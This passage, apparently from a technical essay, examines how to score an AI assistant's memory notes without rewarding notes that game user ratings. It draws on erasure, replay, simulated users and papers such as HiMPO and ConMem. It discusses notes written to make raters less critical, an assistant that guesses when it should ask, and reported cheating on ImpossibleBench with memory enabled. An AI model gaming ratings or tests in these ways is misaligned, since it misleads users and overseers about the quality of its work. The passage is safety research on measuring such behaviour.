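The subtraction removes effects unrelated to the note. If next Friday's report is easy, both L(a) and B will be high, and the note won't get the credit. But a difference score measures everything a note contributes to a rating, including any effect of making the user less critical. To reverse the order of the two notes, the developer would have to subtract something that depends on the note, such as the part of the gain that came from tone instead of better work. A developer who could measure that part directly wouldn't need to erase or freeze the memory.

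### A difference measured on the right answer

Differences are more useful when the quantity that changes is hard to manipulate. In *HiMPO*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) train agents that search for information over many steps and rewrite a compact memory as they go. When the final answer is wrong, the memory may have dropped a key fact, or it may have accurately recorded a search result that was wrong. A reward based on the final answer is the same in both cases, which is the problem they wanted to fix.

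Their solution is to ask how much each rewrite helps the model to predict the right answer. Let z be the right answer, with n tokens, and let H be everything else in view, namely the question and the most recent step. The score of a memory m is the average log-probability

S(m) = (1/n) · log P(z | H, m),

and the gain from replacing the old memory with the new one is

Δ = S(m_new) − S(m_old).

H is the same in both terms, so a misleading search result is already in view in both, and a memory that only repeats it gets almost no credit. The memory is not penalized for the final failure either.

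The weekly report shows why the choice of quantity matters. Suppose the question is which currency the client wants, and the model gives the one-token answer "euros" a probability of 0.2 with the old memory. The note about euros raises this to 0.8, a gain of log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. The note about totals leaves it at 0.2, a gain of zero. The order of the notes reverses entirely because the answer is fixed. Subtracting the old memory's score doesn't affect the order, because that score is a baseline, like B in the difference score.

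In training, Yan and colleagues compare these gains across several attempts at the same question. They give more weight to a gain or loss when it agrees with a second measure, which is how much more natural the note looks to the model once the model has seen the right answer. On a benchmark of multi-part search questions, their method had an average F1 score of 40.2, compared with 37.6 for MemPO, an earlier method that scores the memory as a whole instead of the change. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

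They also checked whether the notes with the most credit mattered. In 250 recorded runs, they replaced one memory with its predecessor, let the agent carry on, and compared the result with a rerun that kept the memory.

| Memory replaced | Average fall in F1 (scale 0 to 1) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the most credit | 0.030 | 0.003 to 0.057 |
| A random one | 0.011 | −0.018 to 0.039 |
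| The one with the least credit | 0.003 | −0.024 to 0.030 |

The order is as expected, but only the first interval excludes zero. Across all 750 replacements, the rank correlation between credit and effect was 0.16, compared with −0.08 for MemPO's credit, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The credit therefore gives some information about which notes matter, but not much about any single note. Training can work with a weak signal if it gets enough examples, but a developer couldn't rely on this one to decide which notes to delete.

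As published, HiMPO would not be safe to combine with user ratings. It gives the words of a memory the sum of two credits, one for the final outcome of the run and one for the gain in answer probability. The first credit is fairly harmless when the outcome is an exact match with a reference answer. If the outcome were next Friday's rating, that credit would again reward the score-raising note. A developer would have to drop the first credit and train notes on the second alone, which none of the paper's ablations does. The paper reports only the reverse case, in which removing the second credit lowers the average share of exactly correct answers from 0.498 to 0.431 for the larger of two models.

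Two other weaknesses follow from the method's design, though the paper doesn't report seeing either in practice. First, the model in training computes the answer probabilities itself, so it could drift towards shorthand that helps its own predictions but means little to anyone else. A separate, fixed answering model, as in *MemBuilder*, makes this less likely. Second, HiMPO cancels any negative memory credit in runs that end with the right answer. Normally, an agent that dropped a fact and later restored it would get no net credit, because the loss would offset the gain. With the loss cancelled, the agent could in principle drop a fact, look it up again and keep the gain.

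HiMPO also works within a single task, where the right answer is available during training. Notes for later sessions would need prepared questions like those in *MemBuilder*, because the right answer for a later session, such as next Friday's report, is not yet known.

### Comparing answers with and without a memory

When no reference answer exists, a judge can compare two answers instead. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to decide whether a system should store a candidate memory. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday, and the assistant warns against it.

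ConMem tries to foresee such mistakes by inventing three future requests. The memory should help with one of them and make no difference to another. The third changes something, such as the person concerned or the date, so that applying the memory could do harm. A model responds to each request twice, with and without the memory. One judge picks the better response without knowing which is which, and a second, who sees the memory, decides whether it caused the difference and whether its influence was useful, unnecessary or risky. Each request then adds to or subtracts from a total:

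| Invented request | Helpful use of the memory | Unnecessary use | Risky use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory should help | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Memory should not matter | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Circumstances have changed | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The system stores the memory if the total is positive and rejects it if the total is negative, and another judge breaks ties. It uses no real later session, so the verdict is available as soon as the assistant writes the note. If a developer used the total as a reward, that reward would be a form of approval, with simulation helping the judge look ahead.

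Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 candidate memories by comparing its decisions about whether to store them with people's own. ConMem matched 75.16 per cent of people's decisions. People had wanted to keep 779 of the memories, so a system that stored everything would have scored 72.2 per cent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on wanted and unwanted memories, is a fairer measure. ConMem's balanced accuracy was 64.15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for storing everything. ConMem's two scores imply that it kept 693 of the 779 wanted memories but rejected only 118 of the 300 unwanted ones. Harm is evidently much harder to foresee than use, even with simulated requests.

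Most of the test cases (780) were directly relevant memories. The others had faults such as reading too much into a remark or relying on outdated facts, and none of the ten categories covers notes that exploit a rater. The third request might still catch some notes of that kind. Suppose the first judge prefers the more confident report, and the second accepts the note about totals as useful (+1.0). If the changed circumstances are that an accountant will read the next report, the same note leads the assistant to neglect figures that the accountant will check, which would count as risky use (−1.5). If the note makes no difference to the remaining request, the total is −0.5 and the system rejects the note. The system would have accepted it if the invented request had only moved the deadline.

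## The cost in data, and what replay and simulation save

Developers can train the assistant's notes by other methods, but they still need erased or frozen scores to train everything else it does in a session and to compare versions of the system. Random erasure produces few of these scores. Nobody seems to have measured the data requirements on a real assistant, so the calculations below apply standard statistics to the invented figures for the weekly report.

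### How many sessions a comparison takes

Suppose the assistant runs N sessions at an erasure rate of ε, so about εN of them get a score. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

σ / √(εN).

Scoring all N sessions would give a standard error of σ / √N, so scoring only the fraction ε with erased memory multiplies the standard error by 1/√ε. When a rating is either good or bad, σ² is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the chance of a good rating. With an empty store, μ is 0.40, so σ² is 0.24. If ε is 0.05 and N is 10,000, the developer has 500 scores and a standard error of 0.022, compared with 0.005 if every session were scored.

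Comparing two versions takes more data. To detect a difference of d, a developer needs about

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

scored sessions from each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. For a difference of 3 percentage points, n is about 4,200. At an erasure rate of 0.05, each version has to run about 84,000 sessions to collect that many scores. With a thousand users who each want one report a week, that would take 84 weeks.

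| Erasure rate | Scores from 10,000 sessions | Standard error | Sessions per version to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.049 | 420,000 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.022 | 84,000 |
| 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 4,200 |

The experiment with 26 fictional companies doesn't show how much data this takes, because Armstrong and O'Rourke plot their network's error only against the number of erased episodes. They mark the curve every 500 erased episodes, so at an erasure rate of 0.05, the network would go through 10,000 episodes in total between marks.

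In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, one participant warns that a very small erasure rate would make learning extremely slow, and that the oracle might hit on a dangerous answer while it was still trying answers more or less at random. Another participant suggests training the oracle offline until it is useful, then using the erased episodes only to keep it up to date. A developer could do the same with the assistant if there were a way to train it without real users.

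Christiano was less worried about how much data is needed. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he expects a sophisticated learner to get most of what it needs from unlabelled cases, so the total would be similar to what a learner with no labels requires. This is more plausible for an oracle, whose labelled and unlabelled questions look alike, than for an assistant with a memory. The assistant has notes in its unscored sessions but not in its erased ones, so what it learns from one kind may not carry over to the other. Freezing the memory instead of erasing it would make the two kinds of session more alike.

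### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* thinks these zeros could mislead the oracle so much that it never learns anything. Another asks why the developer doesn't skip the update in those episodes. The first participant agrees that skipping would solve the problem, but has the impression from talking to Armstrong that Armstrong considers a zero equivalent to skipping, or at worst a delay.

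Which of them is right depends on the learning algorithm. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update is the reward multiplied by a direction, so a reward of zero changes nothing and Armstrong's view is correct. But most practical methods first subtract an average reward. With the zeros included, that average is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so every unscored session counts as slightly worse than average, and training makes the assistant slightly less likely to repeat what it did there. These small changes cancel on average, because the draw doesn't depend on what the assistant did, but they add noise.

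We can see how much by estimating the erased success rate with the zeros left in. Let Iᵢ be 1 if session i is scored and 0 otherwise, and let Rᵢ be the rating that session i gets, or would get, with the store hidden. The inverse-weighted estimate divides each counted rating by ε to make up for the missing ones:

(1/N) × Σᵢ Iᵢ · Rᵢ / ε.

Its expected value is μ, as it should be. The square of a single term averages (σ² + μ²)/ε, so the variance of the estimate is

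((σ² + μ²)/ε − μ²) / N.

With the figures above, the variance is (0.40/0.05 − 0.16)/10,000 = 0.000784, which gives a standard error of 0.028. Averaging only the scored sessions gave a standard error of 0.022, so keeping the zeros requires about 1.6 times as many sessions for the same precision.

The penalty can be much larger when scores are on a different scale. If users give marks out of 10 with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.31 with the zeros and 0.045 without them.

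Some algorithms also learn to predict reward from the situation in which a session starts, and the zeros could distort those predictions. Every session that starts with notes earns zero, while some that start with an empty store earn a good rating. Such an algorithm could learn to predict low reward when the store contains notes, and so reinforce the assistant for leaving it empty. Skipping the unscored sessions avoids this. A design without rewards would also avoid it. Stuart Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a plain sequence predictor can replace the reward-maximising oracle and keep its counterfactual character.

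### What users lose

A user whose assistant has noted the euros has a 0.70 chance of a good report with live memory and a 0.40 chance when the scheduler hides the store. Average success therefore falls by

ε × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

That is 150 fewer good reports over 10,000 sessions. A developer may accept this for reports but not for an assistant that remembers a patient's allergies.

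Lowering the erasure rate spreads users' losses over more time without reducing the total. Whatever the rate, detecting the 3-point difference takes 4,200 erased reports per version. With an average loss of 0.30 good reports for each one, users lose about 1,260 per version. Using the memory store as it stood a week earlier, instead of erasing it, roughly halves the loss, because the chance of a good report falls only to 0.55 and about the same number of scores is needed. The developer could also rerun the report with live memory once the user has rated the erased one, so that the user loses some time but still gets a proper report.

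Drawing separately for each note would require far more sessions. Suppose three notes record the same preference in different words, so that the assistant works without it only if all three are hidden. If the scheduler hides each note independently with probability 0.05, this happens with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 sessions. Collecting 500 such sessions would take 4 million, and at least one of the three notes would be hidden in about one session in seven. A single draw for the whole store, with the same probability, would hide the preference in 500 of every 10,000 sessions.

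### Scoring a copy

Replay means running a copy of a session offline with changed memory and scoring the copy. Next Friday, the assistant writes the user's report with live memory. That night, the developer gives the same request to a copy of the assistant with an empty or week-old memory store and scores what the copy writes. This doesn't affect the report the user receives, so the developer can score all 10,000 sessions instead of 500. The developer also doesn't need a random draw to keep notes out of the score, because the score doesn't use live ratings.

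Replay also reduces the data a comparison needs, because both versions can work on the same tasks. Suppose that on 9 per cent of tasks the new version gets a good rating and the old one does not, and that the reverse happens on 6 per cent. The difference is again 3 points, but the tasks on which the versions agree no longer add noise. About 1,300 tasks, each run once by each version, would be enough.

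The main burden is extra computation. Running one copy of each session roughly doubles the work, whereas freezing preferences in the simulated recommender added less than 15 per cent to training time. HiMPO's comparisons also take less computation than copying sessions, since they only recompute the probability of a known answer. For erasure, one copy of each session is enough, because an empty memory store is a valid baseline for every note.

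The number of copies grows much faster if the developer judges each session's notes against the store as it stood before that session, and still wants to credit the session's other effects on later ones. The second session in a chain then needs one copy, without anything the assistant wrote from session 1 onwards. The third needs two, one without anything from session 1 onwards and one without anything from session 2 onwards. For a chain of T sessions the total is

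1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2,

which is 45 for ten sessions and 1,326 for a year of Fridays.

A developer can avoid most of the reruns by choosing one session per chain at random and rerunning only the sessions after it. For a chain of T sessions, that means (T − 1)/2 reruns on average, or 4.5 for ten sessions. Multiplying the resulting update by T keeps it correct on average, though noisier.

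### What a copy needs

A developer can rerun a session only if they can restore everything it touched to its state before the session. This is easy for a programming task in a sealed environment, fairly easy for a report based on a spreadsheet if someone saved the spreadsheet as it was when the session began, and impossible for a phone call to a client.

The user's side of the conversation is harder to restore. With live memory, the assistant already knows to use euros, so the user never mentions them. The copy with an empty memory asks which currency to use, and the recording contains no answer, so from that point on a person or a program has to play the user.

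Reusing the rest of the recording is also risky, because the user was replying to an assistant that had its notes. If the second message reads "fine, but shorter, like last week", some of the notes' effect reaches the copy through the user. The opening request is safer because the user wrote it before the assistant had said anything in that session, though it too may echo an earlier report.

It may still be better to start from a recording than to invent a session. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* argues this for reinforcement learning in general. Simulating believable experience from scratch is difficult in complex environments and often biases the results, so its method takes recorded episodes and uses a causal model to work out how each would have gone if the system had acted differently. For the weekly report, this would mean keeping the actual client, figures and deadline, and changing only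 the store and whatever follows from it.

### Erasing memory only inside a model

Holtman's oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* goes further by making the erasures only in a model. It learns from records of the real world, finds the action that would be best in the model with the blank screen, and then takes that action in the real world.

In the case of memory, the assistant would learn how users react to reports from live sessions, but choose its actions using a model in which every later session starts with an empty store. All N sessions would supply data, and no user would get a report written without memory.

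The model has to be accurate in a situation that rarely occurs in live sessions. Holtman's partial substitute is records of people reading unrelated answers. The counterpart here would be sessions in which none of the stored notes bear on the task, such as when a user who normally wants reports asks for a translation. New users also start with an empty store. But translating is a different task from writing reports, and new users may be more patient or more sceptical than people who have used the assistant for a year.

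A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* proposes a middle option. The developer decides at random whether people read each prediction, records what happens either way, and trains a model on all the results. The oracle then maximises only the direct effect of its prediction on its score, with the world held as it would have been after an empty prediction. The participant considers zero rewards and shutdowns "over-engineering". For the assistant, random erasures would give the model examples of sessions with erased memory, and the developer could train it on the ordinary sessions too. But the developer would then depend on the model's accuracy.

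### What no experiment can measure

More data would not remove the need for further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, without them, experiments can identify only the effects in their exact objective that occur over a single time step.

For example, suppose this Friday's report can be assured or plain, and each version pleases half of all users. The assistant records whether the user was pleased, and next Friday's report succeeds only if that record matches how the user really felt. To score the assured report with memory frozen at its default, we need both the user's reaction to the assured report and the record that would have followed the plain one.

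If the same people like both reports, the record always matches and the score is 1. If the people who like one report dislike the other, the record never matches and the score is 0. Every experiment gives the same results in both cases, even with ten million users, because each user receives only one report this Friday and can show only one reaction.

Researchers could assume that the two reactions are independent, which would make the score 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simulation can include an assumption like this, and that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower limits on the score. But whether a simulated user likes both reports depends on the simulator's design, so the score is accurate only to the extent that simulated users react like real ones.

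### How faithful are simulated users?

If a simulated user never sees the live notes or anything derived from them, its errors are the same whichever note the assistant wrote, so an unrealistic simulated user doesn't by itself make the score depend on the notes. The errors do still affect what the assistant learns to do during a session and which version of it the developer prefers.

Simulated users are good at passing on information. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a manual check of 2,345 simulated user messages, all of which suited the assistant's previous reply. Of the 2,317 that were supposed to contain a particular piece of information, 98.6 per cent did. This is encouraging for the question about currency, where the simulated user only has to tell the copy "euros".

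Simulated users are less good at behaving like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and wordier, gave more details at once, and complained less when something went wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

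An error of 14 points is a serious problem for a developer looking for a difference of 3. Ten thousand simulated sessions would give a standard error of 0.005 but would not remove the 14-point error. That error would cancel in a comparison if it were the same for every version of the assistant, but it may not be. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Agents' success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Hiding an assistant's memory makes its task harder, so the error for a copy with an empty store could differ from the error for a copy with its notes.

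*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for replay, because its method is nearly what a developer would do when a copy departs from the recording. Chen took real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, stopped each one at several points, and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages on the same scale, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

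The simulated messages were on average 0.09 too keen for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of messages and simulated ones in 13.5 per cent. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error to a fifth of its original size, but the simulated buyers lost interest along with the non-buyers, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. An assistant trained on such replies would learn that pressure works better than it does. The study covered one service. It measured errors one message at a time, so errors over a whole conversation could be larger or smaller.

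A copy also needs a rating, and simulated users give ratings that are too high. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the overall quality of conversations higher than the participants did, by 18 per cent of the scale. A fixed rule could not replace the user's opinion either. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, people judged 70.6 per cent successful.

Automated judges may give unrealistic simulated users high scores. In *ToolTurns* (2026), one judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for a reference set of dialogues. *ToolTurns* attributes much of this gap to the simulated dialogues' length and cooperative, wordy style, and warns against treating the scores as proof that the simulated users are more human.

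*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable. It concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for real ones when evaluating assistants over several turns, especially if the simulator has a profile of the user. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier studies of this sort mostly covered chat, and that the results may not hold when an agent uses tools to carry out a complex task. The weekly report falls somewhere between chat and that kind of task. A developer would have a good profile of a long-time user, but would need to build it without the assistant's own notes, which would otherwise affect the score through the simulator.

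### Using a few real erasures to correct many copies

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The same approach would work for erasure scoring, and a standard statistical method shows how much data it could save.

Suppose the scheduler erases 500 of 10,000 sessions for real, and the developer also runs a simulated copy of all 10,000 with an empty store. In the 500 erased sessions, the developer can see how far the simulated scores are from the real ones, and can correct the average of all 10,000 copies accordingly. If the copies are 14 points too optimistic throughout, the correction removes all 14. Let ρ be the correlation between simulated and real scores for the same session. With the best weighting, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

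σ²(1 − ρ²)/(εN) + σ²ρ²/N.

The first term comes from the part of the real scores that the simulator can't predict, which the developer still has to learn from erased sessions. If ρ is 0.7, the standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.016, as if the scheduler had erased about 935 sessions instead of 500. If ρ is 0.9, it falls to about 0.011. If ρ is only 0.3, running 10,000 copies barely helps, and the standard error is still 0.021.

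## Whether the score still means anything when the system relies on memory

With enough erased sessions and well-corrected copies, a developer can measure very precisely how good the assistant's reports are when its memory is empty. But long-time users almost never get reports written with an empty memory. How useful the figure is depends on the assistant's reliance, meaning how much its behaviour and success depend on its live memory.

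The developer uses the erased score to decide which habits to reinforce and which version to ship, so the score can differ from the live one as long as better versions score higher. Suppose version A gets good ratings for 40 per cent of its erased reports and version B for 44 per cent. The developer ships B, which is the right choice if B also writes better reports for regular clients. When the system relies heavily on memory, B may not, because it may be better at guessing what a stranger wants while A is better at using what it knows about a client of two years.

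The developer can't tell whether the erased score still means anything by comparing the erased ranking with live ratings. Live ratings include the effect of score-raising notes, which erasure is supposed to remove. If the two rankings disagree, either erasure has removed that effect or the erased score no longer means anything.

### How much agents gain from memory

In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) built a memory of tested corrections. When an agent's action fails on a practice task, the system tries up to four small edits from a copy of the same state. It saves any edit that works better, along with the conditions under which it applies. On new tasks, a small trained selector offers the agent at most one saved correction. The memory and the selector stay fixed during the test, and the language model never changes.

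They tried this with two agents. ReAct acts and responds to the results, and Reflexion also writes reflections on its earlier attempts. Averaged over mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems, the scores out of 100 were:

| Agent and model | Without the added memory | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.0 | 57.5 |
| Reflexion, gpt-oss-120b | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.0 | 56.0 |
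| Reflexion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.5 | 71.9 |

With gpt-oss-120b, Reflexion leads ReAct by 8.8 points without the memory, but ReAct leads by 1.5 points with it. A developer's choice of agent would therefore depend on whether the comparison included the memory. ReAct's lead is small enough that it might not appear in a rerun, but Reflexion's larger lead did disappear. With Gemini, Reflexion scores higher with or without the memory.

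This is evidence that a score without memory can rank systems differently from a score with it, but not that the score without memory is the wrong one to use for training. The tasks had checkable answers, and no agent had a user to please. No one had trained the language model with the store either, so we can't infer from the 39.0 how an assistant would perform after months of training with notes.

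How much a system relies on memory also depends on the underlying model. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent forecast real events twice, with and without guidance from its memory. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.14 with memory and 0.19 without. With three other models, the same memory system lowered the error by only about 0.01. A developer who changes the model may therefore have to measure reliance again. The agent also used the gap between its two forecasts to decide which memories to favour, but that gap is a difference score, so it still depends on the memory's effect.

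A gain from memory may also be less useful than it looks. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents work through a stream of tasks and update their memory after each one. They then took the final memory and tested it on tasks the agents had never seen. These are the results, in per cent, for the method that did best during the stream with the model Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Stream, no memory | Stream, with memory | Unseen tasks, no memory | Unseen tasks, with memory |
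|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.8 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 68.6 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| APIBench (choosing software tools) | 64.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 52.9 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 62.5 |

This method came first on all six benchmarks during the stream but on only two of the six sets of unseen tasks. This is partly because it could attempt a task several times, which helps with that task whether or not the resulting notes are any good. The unseen sets were also small. The ALFWorld percentages fit a set of 24 tasks, so the fall from 75.0% to 62.5% would be a difference of three tasks.

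The results of Dong and colleagues give us reason not to treat the live score as the truth, even when nobody is trying to inflate it. They are weaker evidence about frozen scoring, because the memory in the second test was fixed but contained everything the agent had written, so every note could still affect the score.

### When the assistant can see that its memory is gone

An assistant that can tell its memory is empty may behave differently, even if it isn't scheming. For example, it may have learned to take more care with strangers than with regular clients.

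*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how ordinary notes can make agents careless. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmations during a routine clean-up, the agent also skipped them on tasks with much higher stakes. After being asked to be kind, agents endorsed incorrect work. On ImpossibleBench, a test of cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more with memory than without it. The experiments covered mostly one family of models, in scenarios designed to bring out harmful effects. Still, none of this behaviour would appear in a session that started with an empty memory store.

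*MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. The researchers selected 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. They then read the agent's failures on these tasks when it used one of five memory systems, and found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Typically the agent followed a remembered solution without checking whether it suited the present task. A score taken with memory erased would have given the agent full marks on all 76 tasks.

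The best reply is that the erased score was never meant to certify live behaviour, which a developer can check separately. For the weekly report, an accountant could recalculate the totals in a random sample of live reports. If the developer then used the results to choose between versions, notes would again influence the choice, but only by making the totals more or less accurate, so the note "the user never checks totals" would count against the version that wrote it. This works for any aspect of quality that someone can check without relying on the user's impression, which excludes tone and tact.

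### Tasks with no right answer without memory

If the user writes "continue what we agreed" and the store is empty, a report can be right only by luck. If every version of the assistant fails such tasks, their erased scores on those tasks are the same, which makes the overall score less sensitive to differences between versions. If 60 per cent of requests are like this and one version is 3 percentage points better on the rest, the overall erased scores differ by only 1.2 points, and detecting that difference takes about three and a half times as many sessions.

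Some agents depend heavily on memory. The app-testing agent in *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* failed every run without it. The agent again failed all 12 runs when the researchers hid only its general knowledge of the apps or only its stored procedures, but it passed six when they hid only its record of past episodes.

It may be hard to tell in advance which tasks need memory. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared five versions of an embodied agent, one that acts through a physical or simulated body, on the same 100 episodes. The version that could retrieve its past experience solved 29 episodes that no other version solved. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that those episodes had not started from unusual or more difficult positions.

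Training on these sessions can also teach an assistant to guess when it should ask. An assistant that finds nothing in its memory can ask what the agreement was or make a confident guess. If asking earns a good rating 30 per cent of the time and guessing 35 per cent, training reinforces guessing, and the assistant may keep guessing in live sessions whenever its notes are unclear.

The number of requests that rely on memory can depend on the notes. A user whose assistant remembers the euros learns to write "same as last week". Suppose the honest note makes that message 20 percentage points more likely, and the message lowers the chance of a good report with memory erased from 0.40 to 0.10. The honest note then lowers the assistant's expected score by 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 per scored session, so training would discourage it. This is a leak through the user, like a pasted report, except that it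 lowers the score for good notes instead of raising it for bad ones. A developer might leave every "same as last week" request out of the score, but that doesn't remove the leak completely, because the remaining requests may be easier or harder than the ones dropped.

It would be better to restore the missing facts from a source the assistant didn't write. The user could keep a short brief with the client's name, currency and deadline, and the scheduler could leave it visible in every session. The request "Continue what we agreed" would then have a right answer even when the assistant's notes are hidden, as long as the user wrote the agreement down.

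### A poor assistant or an unfamiliar situation?

Even if the task can be done without memory, the assistant may do badly just because it has never worked that way. After long training with notes, it might keep searching the empty folder or apologise for a technical fault. The developer couldn't tell from the low score whether the assistant needed the missing information or was only confused by its absence.

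Researchers who try to explain the decisions of neural networks have had this problem for years. They often test whether part of an input matters by removing it and measuring how much the network's accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the altered inputs are unlike anything the network saw in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Their solution, remove and retrain, removes the supposedly important parts from the training data too and trains a new network on what is left. If the new network also does badly, the removed parts contained useful information.

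Remove and retrain can give very different results from simple removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. For three well-known methods of ranking pixels, researchers could remove the top-ranked 70 per cent before a retrained network became less accurate, because the remaining pixels contained enough of the same information. Hooker and colleagues point out that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

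For the weekly report, remove and retrain would mean training a second assistant that never has a memory. This assistant might learn to find the currency in an attached invoice. Its score would measure how well an assistant can do without notes, which is useful, but the developer wants to rank the assistants that already exist.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the objection needs a different basis. For a single trained network, they say, it is clear that the input changed and the prediction changed with it. The problem is what determines the new prediction. They imagine a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If we replace the word with a placeholder, the model has to classify an input that never appeared in its training data. Its answer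 will depend on its state before training and on chance, not on anything it learned about sentiment.

The same could happen with erased reports. Two versions of the assistant might be equally good, but by an accident of training, one responds to an empty folder by asking a sensible question and the other by apologising. The developer would ship the first because of that difference.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include incomplete inputs in training. They added a second copy of every training text, with most of its words removed and the correct label kept. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, replacing words with zeros could lead to accuracy 10.45 points lower than replacing them with a placeholder, but afterwards the different ways of removing words gave nearly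 the same results.

That last finding suggests an easy check, which is to hide the same notes in three ways: removing the folder, emptying it, and telling the assistant that memory is unavailable. If the erased score differs a lot between the three, the assistant is probably reacting to the unfamiliar situation.

### Hiding memory during training

Image generators show how practice with a missing input can work on a large scale. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, usually guided by a condition such as a caption. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced a way of strengthening the caption's influence, for which the model has to make two predictions, one with the caption and one without. A single network learns to make both. During training, a null marker replaces the caption at random, usually in about 10 per cent of cases according to *Scene Graph Conditioning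 in Latent Diffusion* (2023). When generating a picture, the program combines the two predictions:

prediction = (without caption) + s × (with caption − without caption),

where an s above 1 exaggerates the caption's effect. This only makes sense if the prediction without a caption is a good one and not a confused response to a missing input.

*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains why it is good, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let Y be the target and f the network's prediction, and suppose training minimises the average squared error. The best prediction for any input is then the average of Y over the training cases with that input. The null marker appears in all the cases where the caption was dropped, so

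f(null) = 𝔼(Y | dropped) = 𝔼(Y).

The second step holds because the decision to drop a caption doesn't depend on the picture or the caption. If developers dropped captions only from simple pictures, the network would learn to predict without captions only for simple pictures. For the same reason, an assistant should practise without memory on a random selection of its tasks. An assistant that practised this way only on easy reports would still be unprepared for an empty store when the report was hard.

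The analogy breaks down over which cases can be used for training. An image generator trains on every case, because the target is a real picture with or without the caption. The assistant can't train on ratings of live sessions, because they would again reward the score-raising note. With live memory, it has to learn from something else, such as prepared questions or another model's example. It needs that training because, if it learned only from ratings of erased sessions, it would never practice with notes, and live sessions would be unfamiliar.

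The closest test on a language-model agent is in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The agent operates phone apps and records which items it has dealt with. For each training task, half of the attempts had this record and half did not, and all began from the same starting point. A successful attempt earned 1 point, minus a penalty that depended on how often the agent used the record. The training algorithm compared all the attempts at a task with one another, so it favoured using the record only where that raised success by more than the penalty.

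After training with its memory hidden half the time, the agent completed 76.6 per cent of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark, compared with 74.8 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning, so hiding memory evidently didn't ruin its performance. It used the record in 31.9 per cent of tasks instead of 45.7 per cent, which suggests that it relied on memory less, but the penalty for using the record could explain much of the drop. The record also lasted for only one task, and the agent could still see its own earlier steps when the record was hidden. Attempts with memory counted towards the reward, so this method gives an agent practice at working without memory but doesn't cut the link between memory and reward.

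### Why reliance makes the erasure rate hard to choose

The more an assistant relies on memory, the worse an erased session is for the user, which gives the developer a reason to erase less often. However, an empty store is a more unusual input for an assistant that rarely works without memory, so high reliance is also a reason to erase more often.

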